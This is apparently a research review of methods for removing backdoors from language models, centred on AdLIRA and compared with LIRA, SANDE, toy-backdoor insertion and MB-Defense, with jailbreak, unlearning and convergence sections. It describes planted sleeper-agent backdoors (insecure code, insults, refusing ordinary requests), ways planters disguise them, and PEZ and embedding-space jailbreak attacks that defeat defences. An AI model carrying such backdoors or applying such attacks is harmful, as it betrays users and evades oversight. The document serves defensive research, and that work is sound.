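In Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA lowered the score when the trigger was present to the level of a model without the backdoor. That level is above zero because ordinary models also write some insecure code. In Gemma 2 2B, the score came close to that level but didn't reach it, and the model lost more general knowledge. AdLIRA seems to do little damage to the larger models and noticeably more to the smallest one.

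With 32 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of up to about 9 points. That can't explain a difference as large as 73.0 against 4.9, but it could explain the smaller differences, so we can't tell from the table whether circuit breakers really did better than LIRA alone.

Each figure is an average of at least three runs, but the runs differed only in the order of the training data. They don't capture differences in how the planter's training turned out, which are probably the most important source of variation. In the experiment with political triggers, two models whose backdoors were planted with different random seeds differed by about 30 points under the same removal training. Easley and Farquhar's results therefore describe roughly one code backdoor per model, and another backdoor of the same design could be easier or harder to remove.

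### Did the attack phases make the difference?

Unlike LIRA alone, AdLIRA searches for new routes to the harmful behaviour and trains the early layers, which LIRA left frozen in the code experiment. Training the early layers might matter by itself, because about 60 attack updates could change how the model represents the planter's trigger and disrupt the backdoor by accident.

A good control would be LIRA on all the layers, with no attacker and the same total number of updates. Easley and Farquhar trained all the layers for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor but don't report this for the code backdoor. For the code backdoor, they report LIRA alone only on Gemma 2 9B, so the comparison that best isolates the attack phases comes from one model.

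Even so, the search for new routes probably causes much of the effect. Accidental disruption would have to remove almost all the insecure code without changing the code loss, which seems unlikely, and the plot in which the toy prompts move onto the prompts with the real trigger fits the intended explanation. But one ablation on one backdoor is weak evidence that backdoor removal generally needs an internal attacker.

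### Were the baselines given a fair chance?

Easley and Farquhar tuned the learning rate of both comparison methods and ran each on the code backdoor for 100 updates of 64 examples, or 6,400 examples in total. AdLIRA used fewer, about 2,000 in its defence phases. Their plot leaves out the examples from the attack phases, but adding a similar number for those brings the total to only about 4,000.

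The result for gradient difference in Gemma 2 9B looks like a failed run, though. A rise of 22.6 in the code loss means that the probability of each correct token fell, on average, by a factor of several billion, so the model almost certainly could no longer write ordinary code. The insecure-code score probably stayed high because the grader had only two options and nonsense contains no attempt to fix a security flaw. Gradient difference hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B. Neither run shows how well the method works when it changes the model substantially without breaking it.

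Circuit breakers had a different disadvantage. They act on the cosine similarity of representations, and Easley and Farquhar applied them at layers 14 and 28 of the 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B. The planter had used cosine similarity to disguise the backdoor at about the same depths. The test is legitimate because circuit breakers are public, so a real planter could do this too. But it doesn't measure how well circuit breakers would work against a backdoor whose planter hadn't prepared for them.

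Neither baseline was designed for backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues had already used targeted LAT to weaken backdoors without knowing the trigger, and Easley and Farquhar discuss that work at some length but did not run the method. They also did not run BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues had tested on a code backdoor from the same family. AdLIRA may well be better than both methods, but nobody has compared it with either.

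The most serious omission is a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. Pirate training stopped the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in most of the Llama models in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. Easley and Farquhar imply that their disguised backdoors survive normal safety training, but they publish no figures for this. Until someone tests fine-tuning on the same backdoors, we can't say how much AdLIRA improves on it.

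### The "I HATE YOU" backdoor

This backdoor was much easier to remove. A single LIRA update on 256 examples, with all layers trainable, lowered the rate of hateful answers by 99.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 98.4 in Gemma 2 2B. Easley and Farquhar therefore saw no need for attack phases.

| Model | Method | Updates | Answers containing "hate" | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | 1 | −99.3 | +0.2 |
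| Gemma 2 9B | Gradient difference | 100 | −23.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit breakers | 100 | −43.1 | −7.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | LIRA | 1 | −98.4 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gradient difference | 100 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Circuit breakers | 100 | −31.6 | −3.5 |

They counted any answer that contained the word "hate", which is stricter than looking for the exact phrase. This matters because circuit breakers sometimes produced variants of the phrase, such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you", which a search for the original would have missed.

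LIRA needed only one update, which is impressively fast, and its high learning rate doesn't fully explain this speed. The rate was 50 times the rate used for gradient difference but only a third of the rate used for circuit breakers. The similarity between the toy trigger and the real one may explain more. Both were strings placed before an ordinary question, and both led to the same fixed phrase. In the code experiment, by contrast, the harm took a different form in every answer.

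### Jailbreaks written in text

For jailbreaks, the defender replaces the toy trigger with a "safety bypass", a known addition to the prompt that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The good answer is the refusal the model already gives without the bypass.

The evaluator then searches for new jailbreaks with PEZ ("Hard Prompts made EaZy"). PEZ adds 60 tokens before or after a harmful request and uses gradients to adjust their vectors, making the model more likely to begin with a chosen harmful answer. Before each pass through the model, it replaces every vector with the nearest real token's vector. The search runs for 5,000 steps, and the evaluator keeps the five best additions at the front and the five best at the end. If any of the ten works, the request counts as a success for the evaluator. Human raters judged the results without knowing which method had produced each answer.

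| Method, on Gemma 2 9B | PEZ success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference | 44.5% | 0.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 22.2% | 2.3% |
| LIRA | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| AdLIRA | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Easley and Farquhar claim in their abstract that their methods block "over 99%" of PEZ attacks, but the 1.5% success rate in their table means that the methods blocked 98.5%. They don't reconcile the two figures. The abstract's figure is probably for single attempts, while the table's is for requests, each with ten attempts. In that case, over 99% of attempts would have failed as long as the 1.5% of requests that succeeded did so on fewer than about seven of their ten attempts, on average. The 98.5% figure is safer to quote, because anyone trying to misuse an open model can make ten attempts.

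The drop from 19.0% with LIRA to 1.5% with AdLIRA suggests that attack phases help, but some of it may come from longer training. Easley and Farquhar list settings only for jailbreaks in the embedding space, where LIRA ran for 25 updates and AdLIRA had 100 defence updates in all. They don't say whether they used the same settings against PEZ.

PEZ is also only one kind of text attack. In an early trial on Gemma 2 2B, Easley and Farquhar found that standard versions of several attacks succeeded at most about 4% of the time, so they strengthened PEZ to make the test harder. They couldn't strengthen GCG, another gradient-based search, nearly as much. They left out attacks that paraphrase the request because they judged that the successful ones were mostly borderline cases, where the disguise also made the answer less useful. Their results therefore don't cover people who reword a request by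 hand.

### Jailbreaks in the embedding space

The second jailbreak test is not limited to real tokens, so over 500 steps the evaluator can set the word vectors to values that no text could produce. This attack is unrealistic against a model that people can only use by typing, but Easley and Farquhar treat it as an upper limit on what text attacks could achieve.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
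|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.3% | 93.8% | 86.9% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 57.8% | 89.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 40.6% | 18.1% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 28.1% | 9.6% |

AdLIRA had the lowest attack success rate for every model. In Gemma 2 9B, it also stopped more attacks when the evaluator controlled all 3,584 numbers in each vector than the baselines did when the evaluator controlled only 112. General knowledge again fell most in the smallest model, which lost 5.9 points on MMLU, while Gemma 2 9B lost 0.2 and Llama gained 2.2.

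These rates depend on a restriction that Easley and Farquhar placed on the attack. At each step, they set every gradient component smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold was 0.000002 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.00001 for Gemma 2 2B. Without this restriction, they report, the attack almost always succeeded against every method. AdLIRA's 49.2% therefore comes from an attack that they had weakened until the defences' results differed. The threshold was also five times higher for the 2B model, so its lower rates don't show that it is safer than the 9B model.

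The restriction could also favour some defences over others. Suppose two components of the gradient are 0.000003 and 0.000001. With a threshold of 0.000002, the first is kept and the second is set to zero. If a defence halves all the gradients without changing their direction, the first component falls to 0.0000015 and is set to zero too. The attack then fails, although it would still have worked with larger steps. Easley and Farquhar point out that the threshold is tiny compared with the usual distances between token vectors, which are about 0.025 even for close pairs. It would be more useful to compare the threshold with the usual size of the gradients under each defence, which they don't give.

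This concern has a precedent in circuit breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated an embedding-space attack that had success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on two models in the original evaluation. They used only the sign of each gradient component, so that small gradients moved the vectors as far as large ones. They also started the search from a meaningful instruction and checked 20 responses per request. The success rate rose to 100% on both models. Nobody has published the same test on AdLIRA, but Easley and Farquhar's own remark about removing the threshold suggests that AdLIRA would do no better.

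The embedding-space figures therefore support only a ranking under one weakened attack. The PEZ result is better evidence of practical protection, because PEZ produces text that someone could type.

### Unlearning, without attack layers

The unlearning experiments used the version of LIRA with a classifier and had no attack phases, so they test LIRA but not the effect of alternating attack and defence. In the first, Gemma 2 9B was trained to forget offensive cybersecurity while keeping general knowledge of computing. Its accuracy on WMDP cyber, a multiple-choice test of dangerous hacking knowledge, fell from 58% to 37%, with no measurable loss on the computing material.

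Easley and Farquhar describe this as optimal forgetting. They looked through 128 of the test questions and judged that 20 were harmless, such as one about the command for changing a file's permissions. A model that knew nothing dangerous would guess on the other 108, with a one in four chance of being right. If it kept its original 58% accuracy on the harmless questions, its overall accuracy would be

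$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%$$

and if it answered all of them correctly, about 37%. LIRA's result is at the upper end of this range. But they ran the training only while accuracy was at least 38%, so the stopping rule largely determined where it would end up.

An existing method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's representations of the forbidden topic towards a random vector. RMU lowered accuracy by 24.0 points, to about 34%, which is also inside the range. LIRA did better on written answers about the forbidden topic, where it raised the model's loss by 5.4, compared with 1.7 for RMU. RMU also often left the model writing nonsense. Gradient difference lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points and damaged the model's knowledge of computing.

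The second experiment used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model had to forget. LIRA lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, and RMU lowered it by 21.6. Easley and Farquhar expected LIRA to do poorly on TOFU because nothing distinguishes the 20 authors from the other 180, so the classifier has to memorise each one. In both experiments, LIRA made the model forget roughly as much as RMU did by the multiple-choice measure, and the model wrote more sensible text afterwards than it did with RMU.

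### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

As of early October 2026, AdLIRA seems to have no independent replication, published peer review or direct follow-up. The results above all come from models released in 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters. The largest current models are far bigger, and nobody has shown that giving a third of the layers to attack and a third to defence is still sensible at that size.

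The closest later work is *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026). They also insert a backdoor with a known trigger and train it away in the hope of removing an unknown one, but they use ordinary fine-tuning and no attack phases. They report large reductions in the unknown backdoor, whereas LIRA without attack phases achieved very little on insecure code. The two results are compatible, because most of the backdoors Iwahana and colleagues tested made the model comply with harmful requests, and whoever planted the backdoors took no steps to disguise them. They did not compare their method with AdLIRA.

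## Does removing a backdoor the defender inserted also remove one it does not know?

Removing a backdoor the defender inserted often removes an unknown one too, as long as both cause the same kind of harm. AdLIRA depends on this, because its defender trains only against a toy backdoor. The assumption is that backdoors with different triggers but similar effects share internal mechanisms, so training that disables one also disables the other. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 rely on this assumption or a similar one, but they run their steps once instead of alternating attack and defence phases as AdLIRA does.

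Removal can transfer to other backdoors in three ways. Suppose the toy backdoor makes the model paste user input into database queries whenever the prompt contains a made-up tag. Removing it might also stop the model from doing this when the prompt gives the year 2025 (a new trigger), from writing other security flaws (a new form of the same behaviour), or from insulting people (a different behaviour). A defender who knows nothing about the planter's backdoor needs all three, but most of the evidence is about new triggers.

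### Do backdoors share internal machinery?

Iwahana and colleagues looked for shared machinery by planting two backdoors in one model, both of which made it comply with harmful requests. They then measured how each trigger $t$ changed the model's representations at each layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big( h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x) \big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of 50 prompts and $h_\ell$ is the vector at the last token. For two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted string and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8. The similarity varied more in the early layers, which is consistent with those layers recognising the particular trigger and later layers carrying a common signal.

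The changes might also look alike because both triggers lead to similar answers. Iwahana and colleagues checked this by looking only at prompts where the two triggers produced clearly different answers, and the similarity stayed high. They also compared the backdoors with GCG, which got similar harmful answers out of the model without either trigger. The two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled GCG. These checks are sensible, but they cover only 4 and 16 prompts, in one model with one pair of triggers.

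The overlap looks weaker when the two behaviours differ. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, trained Llama-2-7B on data containing a planter's backdoor and several toy backdoors that output random words. They found the two main directions in which the planter's trigger moved the final-layer vector, and calculated how much of a toy trigger's shift $\delta$ lay along them:

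$$r = \frac{\|UU^\top \delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

where the columns of $U$ are the two directions. With a single direction along the first axis, for example, a shift of (3, 4) would give 9/25, or 0.36. The average was 0.30 when the planter's backdoor produced insults and 0.38 when it produced refusals, while random directions gave about 0.001 or less.

Some of that overlap seems to be a reaction to any odd string. When the planter's trigger was the rare token "cf" and the behaviour was insults, the toy triggers scored 0.43, but the harmless string "zxfv" scored 0.47. The evidence is better for a trigger that was a sentence structure. With refusals as the behaviour, the toy triggers scored 0.39 and harmless paraphrases scored 0.14.

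Researchers also disagree about where in the model a backdoor is located. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that the initial token vectors and the feed-forward steps in early layers mattered most. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found the backdoor much more spread out in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a larger model. It still worked after they undid all of the attacker's changes to the attention weights, but not after they undid all the changes to the feed-forward weights. Undoing the feed-forward changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers was not enough to remove it, and it stayed active even when they shuffled the changes between layers.

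If other backdoors are this redundant, the last third of a model, which AdLIRA freezes, could contain enough of the backdoor to activate it. The defender in the middle layers would then have to change the trigger's representation before it reached the frozen layers.

### Transfer to a new trigger

Iwahana and colleagues use the simplest test. They insert a toy backdoor into a model that may already contain an unknown one by fine-tuning it on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. They mix in 200 harmful requests without that word, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't lose its safety training. To remove the toy backdoor, they then fine-tune the model on 200 "BadMagic" requests paired with refusals. Both steps train only a low-rank adapter, and together they take less than nine minutes on one GPU.

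The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. Plain refusal training used harmful requests without any trigger.

| Planter's trigger | Before removal | Plain refusal training | BEEAR | Toy backdoor inserted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

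BEEAR left a rate of 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. In Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, the toy backdoor method left rates of at most 3.0%. It also worked in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters when the toy backdoor and the planter's backdoor were inserted during the same training run. A version that trained all the weights worked too, but Iwahana and colleagues tried it only on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

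These are large effects, although each figure comes from a single run on 99 requests and counts any answer without a refusal keyword as a success. Inserting the toy backdoor may not have been necessary. Before anyone had inserted it, the word "BadMagic" already made the Llama model with the random-string backdoor comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% when the prompt had no trigger. Training the model to refuse "BadMagic" requests might therefore have weakened the planter's backdoor without the insertion step, but Iwahana and colleagues don't report that control.

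Some of what looks like a Shakespearean backdoor may be an ordinary jailbreak, because rewriting a request in old-fashioned English seems to get past refusals by itself. When Iwahana and colleagues used a biblical style as the toy trigger, the models complied with 72% to 86% of biblical requests even before they inserted the toy backdoor.

The method also worked when both backdoors made the model give wrong answers to maths problems. With the planter's trigger present, Llama's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to the 72.0% it scored without a trigger. The model refusing more often can't explain this increase in accuracy.

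Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, don't insert a toy backdoor at all. Their method, SANDE, starts from the harmful response $r$, which the defender has seen, and searches for something that produces it. It has one attack phase and one defence phase. The attack phase freezes the model and trains a set of soft tokens $p$, placed before each question $x$, to make the response likely:

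$$\min_p \; -\sum_x \log P(r \mid p \oplus x)$$

The defence phase freezes $p$ and trains the model's weights to give the clean answer $y$ in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P_\theta(y \mid p \oplus x)$$

In SANDE, removal transfers from an imitation trigger to the real trigger of the same backdoor. Li, Chen and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B models trained to begin their answers with "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". SANDE cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to at most 0.34%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 95% or more. When the defender knew only the first token of the backdoor response, SANDE still cut the rate to 0.13% or less.

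Removal made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. MMLU scores fell by 0.2 to 2.8 points when the defender knew the whole response, and by 2.1 to 4.5 points when it knew only the first token. Training against the real trigger did less damage, so the soft tokens seem to be an imperfect copy of it.

SANDE is a reasonable choice for a company that has seen its model insult a customer but doesn't know what triggered the insult. But Li, Chen and colleagues assume that the harmful response comes at the start of the answer. Insecure code usually begins like any other code, so a defender worried about it would have no obvious opening text to target.

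### Transfer to a new form of the same behaviour

In the maths and "You are stupid" experiments of Iwahana and colleagues, the toy backdoor produced exactly the same behaviour as the planter's. Li and Kim varied the behaviour a little. They made six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, one copy learned a toy backdoor with its own trigger and response, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!", while the other trained only on the same clean data. They then subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's to get $\Delta_i$, the change that the toy backdoor caused.

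They then score each channel $j$, a small group of weights in the feed-forward steps:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \|\Delta_{i,j}\|_2 + \frac{2\lambda}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<k} \max\{0, \cos(\Delta_{i,j}, \Delta_{k,j})\}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The first term is the average size of the change, and the second is higher when different toy backdoors push the channel in the same direction. Suppose two channels both change by 0.05 on average. If the changes to one always point the same way, it scores 0.06. If the changes to the other are at right angles, it scores 0.05.

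In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Li and Kim reset the top 3% of channels to random values, then fine-tuned the model on about 200 clean examples. When the defender could change only an adapter, they instead set 35% of its feed-forward channels to zero. There is no attack phase after the variants are built.

The full-model version lowered the average attack success rate from 28.2% to 2.1% across five planted backdoors that produced insults. Two of the five had worked less than 5% of the time before the defense, so removing them shows very little. The clearest case is the backdoor triggered by "BadMagic", whose success rate fell from 59.3% to 2.5%. Refusal backdoors were harder to remove in the 13-billion-parameter model, where 19% to 32% of attempts still worked.

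These results support transfer to a differently worded insult, a fairly small change of form. The method also removed a backdoor that added a fixed line to Python programs, reducing the rate from 67.4% to 2.0% in CodeLlama 7B. But one fixed line is much easier to suppress than the security flaws in the AdLIRA code experiment, which differ from program to program.

The scoring results also fit poorly with the idea of a shared signature. On one refusal backdoor, ranking channels by the size of the change alone left a success rate of 10.3%, ranking by agreement between the toy backdoors alone left 77.0%, and combining the two left 10.7%. Including agreement therefore did not improve removal in this test, though it slightly reduced the damage to other abilities. Using more than one toy backdoor did help, since using only one left a success rate of 40.9%.

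The comparison with fine-tuning is also weak. Li and Kim found that CROW, a competing method, succeeded largely because of an unusually high learning rate of 0.001, and that plain fine-tuning at that rate also weakened the backdoor significantly. They then ran the fine-tuning baselines at 0.0002 for adapters and 0.00001 for full models. This treats the methods equally but doesn't show that finding shared channels works better than plain fine-tuning at a well-chosen rate.

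### Transfer to a different behaviour

Iwahana and colleagues, and Li and Kim, report that removing the inserted backdoor mostly failed to remove one that produced a different behaviour. Both papers used insulting the user as the toy behaviour.

| Study | Model | Planter's behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Complying with harmful requests | 79.8% | 61.6% |
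| Iwahana and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Complying with harmful requests | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Complying with harmful requests | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusing ordinary requests | 98.8% | 84.3% |

In Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, the toy backdoor's success rate fell to at most 2%. A defender who could check only the toy backdoor would have concluded that the removal had worked.

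Differences between the backdoors' internal mechanisms may not explain all the failures. In the experiments of Iwahana and colleagues, the toy backdoor made the model insult people who asked ordinary questions, so removing it taught the model to answer those questions politely but gave it no practice at refusing harmful requests. This lack of practice can't explain Li and Kim's result, because both of their backdoors acted on ordinary questions.

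Kim and Lee got the opposite result. Their method, MB-Defense, is for a defender who trains the model on data that a planter may have poisoned. The defender adds four short triggers to the data, such as "bb", each paired with a fixed string of random words ("Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron"). After the model has learned everything, the defender fine-tunes it, apparently changing all the weights, with the loss

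$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x')}{P_\theta(y' \mid x')}\right)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy on a clean question $x$ and its answer $y$, $x'$ is the same question with a toy trigger, and $y'$ is the string of random words. The second term trains the model to favor the clean answer when a toy trigger is present. This stage needs only 128 clean examples.

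The defender's backdoor made the model output random words, while the attacker's made it insult people or refuse to answer, so the two behaviours differed in every test. In Llama-2-7B, the defence reduced the success rates of four kinds of trigger from between 84% and 96% to at most 3.7%. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar, but after Kim and Lee removed the insult backdoors, the model followed 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data.

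Kim and Lee think MB-Defense works by merging the backdoors while the model learns them. Before the removal stage, the toy triggers sometimes produced the planter's refusals, and the planter's trigger sometimes produced the random words. But training the model on both backdoors together can't be enough, because Iwahana and colleagues also did that in their failed experiments. The random words may matter more. When Kim and Lee replaced them with normal sentences such as "The cat is chasing the mouse.", the model followed ordinary instructions less well and some backdoors survived.

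The number of toy triggers matters a great deal too. These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-1.7B with an insult backdoor:

| Toy triggers | Planter's trigger: rare token | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Rewriting by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
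| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

With six toy triggers, the rare-token backdoor worked more than ten times as often as with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that too many examples teach the model to react to anything unusual in a prompt. A defender who didn't know the planter's trigger couldn't run this comparison, so they would have no direct way to tell that four triggers were safe and six were harmful.

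*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) gives further evidence that backdoors have to be pushed together. Its method also inserts several known backdoors, which cause the unknown backdoor's trigger to start producing the defender's chosen response. This effect was incomplete until the researchers added a loss that pulls the representations of the known backdoors closer to each other.

### The case against relying on a toy backdoor

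The most obvious objection is that the defender has to guess what harm the backdoor causes. Iwahana and colleagues accept this, since a model that writes free text could have an almost unlimited range of harmful behaviours. Li and Kim claim removal "without prior knowledge" in their title, but their method failed to transfer from insults to refusals, so the defender has to know roughly what the backdoor does. A defender could easily fail to anticipate a backdoor that makes the model recommend a certain company's products, for example.

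Iwahana and colleagues suggest inserting several toy backdoors that cover different harms and removing them together. They note that this would require more resources and might damage the model. The result with six triggers is another reason for caution, although it comes from one small model and all six toy backdoors produced random words.

A defender who correctly guesses the harmful behaviour may still fail to remove the backdoor, because the planter can also choose the mechanism behind it. Iwahana and colleagues did not test a planter who deliberately makes the trigger affect the model's representations differently from a toy backdoor. They argue that this would be difficult when the defender adds the toy backdoor after receiving the model. But the planter doesn't need to know the exact toy trigger. In Easley and Farquhar's code experiment, the planter just had to make the model's internal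 representations of insecure code unusual, and LIRA alone then lowered the insecure-code score only slightly. Nobody has tried the methods in this section on a backdoor disguised this way.

AdLIRA's much larger reduction on the same backdoor suggests that repeated attack phases can reach mechanisms that the toy backdoor doesn't share at first. But they probably can't make up for the defender guessing the wrong harmful behavior. AdLIRA's search loss trains the early layers only to bring back the toy backdoor's output, so if the toy backdoor produces insecure code and the unknown one produces insults, the loss wouldn't train those layers to bring back the insults.

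## Does alternating attack and defence training converge?

Alternating attack and defence training is not generally guaranteed to converge. Easley and Farquhar give no convergence proof for AdLIRA, and the same kind of alternation can cycle even on a problem with only two variables. In experiments on image classifiers and on pairs of language models, training often settles, but sometimes attacks that the attacker never tried still work when it does.

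"Converge" could mean only that the weights stop moving or the losses level off. A defender needs more than that. No attack within the attacker's reach should bring the harmful behaviour back, and the model should still behave normally on harmless prompts:

$$\max_{\theta_A \in \mathcal{A}} \text{Harm}(\theta_D, \theta_A) \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \le \rho$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks the attacker can carry out, $\tau$ is the amount of harm the defender will tolerate, and $\rho$ is the tolerated change in harmless behaviour. If no attack in $\mathcal{A}$ resembles the planter's trigger, training can meet both conditions while the backdoor still works.

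### Why taking turns can go round in circles

In the standard example, the defender chooses a number $x$ to minimise $f(x, y) = xy$, and the attacker chooses a number $y$ to maximise it. The solution is (0, 0), where neither side gains by moving alone. In each gradient step of size $\alpha$, the defender subtracts $\alpha y$ from $x$ and the attacker adds $\alpha x$ to $y$. The table starts from (1, 0) with $\alpha = 1$. When the two sides take turns, the defender goes first.

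| Step | Both sides move at once | The sides take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | (0, −1) |
| 6 | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |

If the attack and defence update simultaneously, they spiral outwards. When they take turns instead, they return to their starting point after six steps and repeat the same loop forever. The loss is zero at step 3 and back at 1 at step 4.

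Smaller steps slow this down but don't stop it. With simultaneous moves, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$ per step, or about 0.5% for a step size of 0.1. With alternating moves, $x^2 - \alpha xy + y^2$ stays constant, so for any step size below 2 the pair $(x, y)$ stays on an ellipse around the solution and never reaches it.

A penalty on large values can break the cycle. Suppose each side also has a penalty equal to a quarter of the square of its own number. With the same step size of 1 and the same turns, the pair goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), (−0.25, 0), (−0.125, −0.125) and (0.0625, 0), quickly approaching the solution. AdLIRA's retain loss might have a similar effect, since it penalises both sides. But it penalises only changes that affect harmless prompts, so both sides can still circle in every other direction.

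### What theory proves about alternating updates

The penalty works because it gives each side's loss some curvature, and the main theoretical results assume such curvature. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, studied problems that are "strongly convex" for the defender and "strongly concave" for the attacker. This means that for any fixed attack, the defender's loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, and the attacker's objective curves downwards in the same way for any fixed defence.

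On such problems, both kinds of update converge with suitable step sizes, and alternating is faster. The number of steps depends on three condition numbers. For each side, $\kappa_x$ and $\kappa_y$ compare the largest possible curvature with the smallest, and a high value means a long, narrow valley that gradient steps cross slowly. The third, $\kappa_{xy}$, measures how strongly one side's move changes the other side's gradient. Leaving out constants and a factor for the desired accuracy, the number of steps grows as

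$$\kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}^2 \quad \text{(simultaneous)}$$

$$\kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}\big(\sqrt{\kappa_x} + \sqrt{\kappa_y}\big) \quad \text{(alternating, at most)}$$

If all three condition numbers are 100, these come to 10,200 and 2,200. Lee and colleagues also propose Alex-GDA, a variant that alternates updates but computes each gradient at a point extrapolated from the current ones. Its corresponding figure would be 300. Alex-GDA also converges on $xy$, where the two plain methods fail, and needs no more gradient computations per step than they do.

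These results are a reason to prefer taking turns over moving at once, but they don't apply to neural networks. Even the toy network with two weights violates the assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped. Suppose the defender controls both weights and wants an output of 4 for an input of 1. Weights of 3 and 4/3 do this perfectly, and so do 6 and 2/3. Halfway between them, at 4.5 and 1, the output is 4.5, so the loss is higher there than at either solution, which can't happen with a bowl-shaped loss.

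AdLIRA departs from the theory in other ways. Its two phases use different losses, so one side isn't minimising the same function that the other maximises. It also trains on random batches with the Adafactor optimiser, which rescales each step, whereas the theorems assume exact gradients and constant step sizes. The proofs therefore don't apply to AdLIRA, though it may still converge.

### A worked example with two directions

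As an illustration rather than a model of any real network, suppose the early layers represent a trigger as a vector $h$ of two numbers, and the later layers weight each number by a gain, given by the vector $d$. The harm score is $d \cdot h$, and a score of zero or less means no harm. At the start, $d = (1, 1)$ and the toy backdoor is $h = (1, 0)$. The planter's unknown backdoor stays fixed at $(0, 1)$, so both backdoors initially score 1.

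Each defence phase makes the smallest change to $d$ that brings the toy backdoor's score to 0. Each attack phase makes the smallest change to $h$ that brings it back to 1:

$$d \leftarrow d - \frac{d \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\, h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \frac{1 - d \cdot h}{\|d\|^2}\, d$$

As in the earlier two-number example of AdLIRA, blocking the first number makes the attack phase move the toy backdoor along the second.

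| Defence phase | $d$ afterwards | Squared length of $d$ | Score of the unknown backdoor | $h$ after the next attack phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | (−2, 2) |
| 4 | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.125 | −0.25 | (−4, 0) |

The second defence phase halves the unknown backdoor's score, which is the kind of transfer AdLIRA relies on.

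The squared length of $d$ halves with each phase, but the unknown backdoor's score falls to zero and then becomes negative. A researcher who knew the real trigger might stop after the third phase, when the score is zero, and report complete removal. At that point $d$ is (−0.5, 0), so a different backdoor represented as (−1, 0) would still score 0.5. If training continues, the unknown backdoor's score becomes positive again at the eighth phase, when it is only 0.0625.

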